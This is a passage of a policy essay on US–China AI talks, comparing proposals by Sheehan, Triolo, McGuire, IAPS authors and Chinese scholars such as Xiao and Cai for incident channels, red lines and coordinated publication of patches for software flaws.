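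Sheehan suggests sharing a technique, even with an adversary, if it makes a model, say, 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Sharing a finished patch does well by that standard, unlike sharing an unpatched flaw, because the patch protects every hospital that installs it and gives a spy only a few days to exploit one flaw. His approach fits public release and shared funding, which each country could support for its own reasons, better than it fits a promise not to use flaw notices for attacks, which each government would make only if the other did too.

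The analyst Paul Triolo goes further and proposes a crisis mechanism in which the two governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, stolen models, use by criminals and other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the first talks. They are probably right about a red line for cyber operations in general, given how long both countries have argued over them. A rule against using a flaw that the other side has just reported would be much narrower and might be a sensible place to begin.

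Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy in Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that binding limits should wait. He thinks Beijing won't accept real constraints while it believes it can catch up, that nobody could verify an agreement now, and that China probably wouldn't keep one. He would allow narrow talks on safety but tighten export controls to widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then have more reason to negotiate and more reason to fear that the US would use its superior models to detect cheating.

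His argument is strong against a reciprocal delay, which depends on secret tests and hidden use, but weak against publishing patches at an agreed hour, because anyone can see whether each side has published. A longer American lead also would not reveal whether Beijing had kept a particular flaw.

Triolo doubts that talks on safety could survive a sharper American effort to hold China back, according to Domino Theory. They have survived some of it so far. Trump and Xi still met three days after Washington tightened chip controls on November 16, 2026. The meeting is weak evidence that talks would last, because neither government had yet asked the other for anything difficult.

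*Before parity* falls between these positions. It would tie deeper cooperation to measurable changes in China's hacking, the kind of bargaining Sheehan rejects. This condition could backfire if applied to joint repair. If Washington withheld patches until China stopped hacking American power stations, openEuler would still get them the day they were published, and Washington would lose the chance to test whether Beijing could keep a small promise.

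The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has the most developed plan for talks between officials. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set procedures for reporting incidents, and review past incidents. It would have separate groups for technical, industry and cybersecurity representatives. They modelled it on an agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. The Center for American Progress also proposes a working group, along with an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings.

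Karson and Koh, writing for the same institute, propose a voluntary incident channel limited to technical facts, with no exchange of intelligence or arguments about blame. They suggest that the State Department and China's foreign ministry could run it, with support from the American centre that tests AI models and China's internet regulator. These are reasonable hosts for news of a rogue AI, but for a flaw in Pixfold the diplomats would have to bring in CISA and CNCERT/CC. China's internet regulator already works with CNCERT/CC, according to the Asia Society.

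That paper also warns that in both countries the people who understand advanced models often lack the authority to make decisions, while the decision-makers lack the technical knowledge. This gap is smaller for patches, because CISA and CNCERT/CC already handle flaws every day. Neither can order its country's spies to leave a flaw alone, however, so someone close to each president would have to do that.

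### How specific are the Chinese proposals?

The most detailed Chinese proposal comes from Xiao (2026), the Tsinghua scholar who wants the governments to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* also suggests that the two sides identify kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled attacks. Experts could meet in third countries to avoid risking trouble at home for taking part.

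Xiao goes further towards joint repair than most American authors do, but leaves out the details that would make it work. Xiao sets no deadline for notifying the other side, doesn't say whether a government may use a flaw after being told about it, and doesn't mention China's ban on sending unpublished flaws abroad. The essay's term "AI vulnerability" could mean a flaw in Pixfold that an AI found, or only a flaw in an AI model.

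Other Chinese proposals from around the May summit are more general, judging by the summaries in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggests sharing incident reports, testing methods and early warnings about risks such as cyberattacks. She says China would not accept a passive role in a system whose rules the United States wrote alone. In a post that many people read as Beijing's terms for the September talks, Chinese state television asked Washington to separate real security threats from commercial rivalry, and to open its own AI companies to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

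Cai's condition would rule out Chinese participation in Gold Eagle as it stands, but not an agreed hour for publishing patches or a week's notice that makers in both countries gave each other on the same terms.
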